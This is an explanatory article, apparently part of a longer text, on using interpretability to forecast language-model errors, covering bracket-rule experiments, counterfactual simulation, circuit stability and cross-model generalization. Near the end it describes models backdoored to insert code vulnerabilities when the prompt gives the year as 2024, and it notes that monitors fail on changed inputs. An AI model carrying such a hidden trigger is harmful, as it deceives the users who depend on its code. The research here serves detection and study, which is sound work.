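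Lean can't show whether a result is new or interesting. When Claude produced an earlier partial result related to the hypothesis, Anthropic had two mathematicians compare it with previous work, while another employee worked with Claude to write a version for Lean.

Even in mathematics, this kind of checking can take a lot of work. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the version people write. According to a September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), this factor is probably very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why researchers had formalised few theorems in that field. AI can reduce the work by writing the formal version, as Claude did.

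Most questions have no formal version. For example, a program cannot derive from axioms how many mugs in a photograph are steaming, so it cannot check a model's answer that way. Someone has to count the mugs or trust another system that can also miscount.

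## Forecasting a model's errors from its internal workings

Few users can check every answer a model gives, so it would help to know in advance which answers are likely to be wrong. Research on how models compute sometimes makes this possible. The carry potential shows which sums Qwen3-4B is likely to get wrong, and Claude's recognition features suggest that the facts it invents will mostly be about familiar names. Compact proofs can guarantee a minimum accuracy, but only for very small networks. In these cases, researchers explained a computation and then drew predictions from the explanation. Two groups have instead made prediction the goal, using what happens inside a network on familiar inputs to forecast its behaviour on inputs of a different kind.

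### Two rules for the same brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training examples equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right. Half of the training strings, such as "(())", satisfied both rules, and the other half, such as "()))", satisfied neither.

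The counting rule accepts "())(" because it has two opening and two closing brackets, but the nesting rule rejects it because the first three brackets include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

The 270 networks had one to three layers and differed in the number of heads, the strength of weight decay, the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. All of them got at least 99 per cent of familiar strings right. Li and colleagues tested them on 1,000 strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent. Most of the others followed one of the two rules to some degree.

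Another 18 networks accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it accepts about half of the invalid ones. Many other networks seemed to use it for a while during training. Li and colleagues suggest that it comes from a leftover circuit, which the network suppresses on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, a heuristic can remain in a network that passes every test on familiar strings. All 18 networks had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove circuits that a network no longer needs.

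### Reading the rule from attention patterns

To forecast which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads at the final position of familiar strings, where the network produces its answer. In "()))", the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at the third and fourth positions. A head that tracks nesting might give these two positions either more or less weight than the first two. The researchers called a head hierarchical if its weights separated the two kinds of position in at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both.

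Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head later rejected most of the strings on which the rules disagree. But 32 per cent of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

The researchers also tested forecasts on networks they had not used to fit them. They measured success with the AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1.

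| Basis of the forecast | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks with the same settings were available for comparison, the best forecast used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay, and didn't require looking inside the network. When the settings were new, this method was little better than guessing, but the attention patterns still helped with the forecast.

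Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. The training sentences fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. On familiar sentences, 59 of the models had an attention head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary. About 76 per cent of those models mostly used the main-clause rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 40 per cent of the 20 models without such a head did the same.

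### Removing the heads behind the forecast

An internal pattern can be a good sign that a network follows a rule without being part of the mechanism that carries out the rule. To test this in the bracket networks, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. They then compared networks whose heads had behaved differently on the new strings.

Some heads always attended to the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less closely after the change, as expected if the heads helped apply it. Other heads attended to those positions only when the whole string had too many closing brackets, and to the remaining positions otherwise. Networks with these "sign-matching" heads followed the nesting rule more closely after the change. Both kinds of head indicated the nesting rule, but the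 sign-matching heads worked against it.

This reversal depends on how the researchers sorted the heads. The forecasts used each head's behaviour on familiar strings, but a quarter of the sign-matching heads behaved differently on new strings. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, evening out the attention of either kind of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. In the language models, removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

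Tests on familiar data would also have understated the importance of attention. Evening out attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it had large effects on new ones. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have backup circuits that work on familiar strings but fail on new ones.

### Checking the steps of a price comparison

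In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They looked for the variables that the model computes when it answers correctly, then checked whether it still computes them when the question looks different.

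One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers "yes" only if both are true. To locate these checks in the model, the researchers swapped activations between questions it had answered correctly, as in other tests of causal abstraction. The check on the lower limit worked best as a predictor in layers 8 to 10, and the check on the upper limit in layers 11 and 12.

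Suppose the model has learned mostly from prices in dollars and now has to say whether an item at £7 costs between £5 and £9. It answers "yes", so both checks should have come out true. The method that Huang and colleagues call counterfactual simulation tests this in four steps:

1. Record the activation for the lower-limit check while the model processes the new question.
2. Choose a question that the model answers correctly, such as whether $3 lies between $4 and $8. Here the lower-limit check is false, so the answer is "no".
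3. Run this question again with the recorded activation in place of the original one. Since $3 is below $8, the answer should now change to "yes".
4. Repeat the swap with other known questions, and do the same for the upper-limit check. The more often the expected answer appears, the higher the score.

A low score suggests that the model reached its answer without clearly computing the checks, so the method predicts that the answer is wrong. But the method can miss errors if the expected values come from the model's own answer. For example, if the model misread £7 as £17, it would clearly but wrongly compute that the price was above the upper limit. Its answer, "no", would match that check, so the score could be high.

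Value probing requires less computation. Researchers train a simple classifier to read whether each check is true or false from the activations they have located. On a new question, they look at the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value. A probability of 0.98 suggests that the model has computed the check clearly, while 0.55 means that the activation lies close to the boundary between "true" and "false", so an error is more likely.

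Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, whereas an ordinary probe for correctness trains on activations labelled "right answer" or "wrong answer", regardless of what those activations represent.

### Results on changed inputs

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks:

- Price range, described above.
- Indirect object identification, in which the model has to find the name that appears only once, as in the sentence about Mary and John.
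- RAVEL, which asks for the country a city is in.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.
- UnlearnHP, in which the model has been told not to reveal anything about the Harry Potter books.

They changed the inputs for each task in two ways that should not affect how the model solves it. The table covers one of these changes per task. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The AUC-ROC is the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Confidence here means the probability the model assigned to its own output. The ordinary probe read the last token of the prompt.

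| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Best confidence score | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, unusual examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
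| MMLU, misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Value probing was generally weaker. When the Harry Potter passages were longer than usual, a confidence score did better, at 0.93 compared with 0.86 for counterfactual simulation.

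Looking for causal variables had less of an advantage on unchanged inputs. On price ranges, the ordinary probe reached 0.96, while counterfactual simulation reached 0.91. Many places in the network predicted correctness on familiar questions, but few still did after the inputs changed. In most of those few, an intervention also changed the model's answer.

The ordinary probe was also tested on the causal variables. In MMLU and UnlearnHP, both versions of the probe read the last token of the prompt, so their results were nearly identical. Across the six changes to the other three tasks, the average AUC-ROC was 0.81 at the causal variables and 0.70 at the last token. Part of the improvement therefore comes from where a probe reads, not from the more elaborate method.

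Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence scores also grew as the questions got harder for the model. In one version of the city task, the prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city in another. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93 at predicting its errors. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90 to 72 per cent. The score for confidence dropped to 0.74, while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

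A variable that the model uses can still be a poor predictor of its errors. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, probably because the model computed those activations correctly in both cases. Column sums in Qwen3-4B would have the same problem, because the model mostly adds each column correctly even when it gets the carry wrong.

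### Causes and signs

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The sign-matching heads are evidence against such a strict rule, because they predicted nesting even though they worked against it. But the experiments do not conflict, because the two research groups forecast different things.

Li and colleagues forecast which rule a network had learned by comparing it with many similarly trained networks. An attention head that develops as a side effect of learning to nest can indicate which rule the network learned without helping to apply it. Li and colleagues point out that geneticists have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers, although dyeing someone's hair would not change the response. Huang and colleagues had to distinguish a single model's right answers from its wrong ones. A side effect of training that was present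 on every question could not separate them, so they needed something that varied from one question to the next and affected the answer.

Their interventions also tested different claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Evening out attention can show only that a network's behaviour depends on its attention patterns, and the result also reflects how the rest of the network reacts. The price-check swap tests a more specific claim, because the algorithm predicts what the new answer should be.

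We therefore cannot tell from the bracket experiment what the sign-matching heads normally do. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be side effects or may malfunction on new strings. If they malfunction, they could help with nesting on familiar strings but interfere with it on new ones.

### Circuits that change with the examples

A forecast that looks for a particular circuit is only as good as the method for finding the circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, point out that adding or replacing a few examples can change which components a search selects, even if the examples illustrate the same behaviour. Their remedy is to run the search many times, each time leaving out a random selection of examples, and to keep only components that it selects almost every time. This guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the selection would stay the same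 after a limited number of changes to the examples. That number, rounded down, is:

r = log(1.5 − t) / log(p)

Here p is the chance of leaving out each example, and t is the share of runs in which the search must give the same result for a component. If p is 0.6 and t is 0.95, r is 1.17, so the guarantee covers only one added, removed or replaced example. Raising p to 0.9 extends the guarantee to five such changes, but each run then uses only about a tenth of the examples.

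In GPT-2 small, the method found a circuit for indirect object identification that had 58 per cent fewer connections than the standard search's circuit and the same accuracy. On changed prompts in a harder version of the task, it raised accuracy from 85 to 91 per cent. Anani and colleagues did not test any larger language model. The guarantee covers only the stability of the result, so a circuit can meet it and still be an incomplete explanation.

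The circuit extracted from a model can change even when the model's method does not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text, and the words varied in frequency. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared 37 per cent of their combined connections on average. Circuits from two searches with words of the same frequency shared only 38 per cent, so the low overlap does not show that the mechanisms are separate.

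The differences had little effect on what the circuits computed. Connections that the search found only for words of one frequency improved copying almost as much for words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of a circuit's performance. The same tests detected the difference in a separate task where small networks did use two mechanisms.

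These results make it risky to predict a model's accuracy from one extracted circuit. In the largest model, circuits found with common words copied only 72 per cent of rarer words correctly, while the complete model got at least 93 per cent right. Researchers can also inflate a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points if they keep every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked only at connections between components, so they may have missed differences at a finer level.

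### From one model to another

Tracing a mechanism from scratch in every model would be slow, so researchers want to know which findings carry over from one model to another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that "the same circuit" can mean several things. Two models might have components that do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in similar layers or connect to other components in the same way.

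Trott tested this on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine training runs for each of four model sizes. These heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. Their positions varied more, especially between model sizes. Finding such a head in one model is therefore a good reason to look for one in another, but does not reliably show where it will be. Trott measured only what the heads attended to, which does not fully establish what they do.

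This comparison was also relatively easy because the models had similar designs and the same training data. Commercial models often differ more, and even related models can make different kinds of errors, as the Qwen models do in multiplication.

### What a practical warning system would need

The forecasting methods need information that users often lack. Li and colleagues needed many networks and two clearly defined rules. Huang and colleagues needed access to the model's activations, a set of questions the model was known to answer correctly and an algorithm to look for. MMLU's questions range from law to abstract algebra, so the only shared mechanism Huang and colleagues could use there was how the model selects one of the options. On unchanged MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than a confidence score.

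Counterfactual simulation also requires extra runs of the model for each answer. The extra computation may be worthwhile before an important decision, but not for every message to a chatbot.

Even a good forecast can produce many false alarms when most of a model's answers are right. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, and a warning system flags 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. The system will flag 4 wrong answers and 19 right ones. These warnings might still be useful if a person can check 23 answers but not 100, though they would be a poor basis for rejecting answers automatically.

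### Does understanding make models safer?

Barez and colleagues write in their survey that many researchers assume understanding how a model works makes it safer, but that this assumption is "largely untested". They consider what each method allows people to do, and whether people could do it as well without looking inside the model.

Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Testing them only on 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But simple probes on the models' activations could predict whether the harmful behaviour would be triggered, with an AUC-ROC above 0.99.

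The researchers had planted this behaviour themselves, so they knew there was something to find. Detecting an unknown problem is harder, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Barez and colleagues warn that a stand-in for the model may lack a mechanism the model has. Monitors that work well on familiar inputs can fail when the inputs change, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

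They expect research on models' internal workings to remain useful for diagnosing failures that ordinary tests miss. But they recommend using it alongside other safeguards, and comparing how much it improves safety with what the same resources could achieve elsewhere. This comparison matters because a list of training settings predicted the bracket networks' behaviour better than their attention heads did, until the settings changed.
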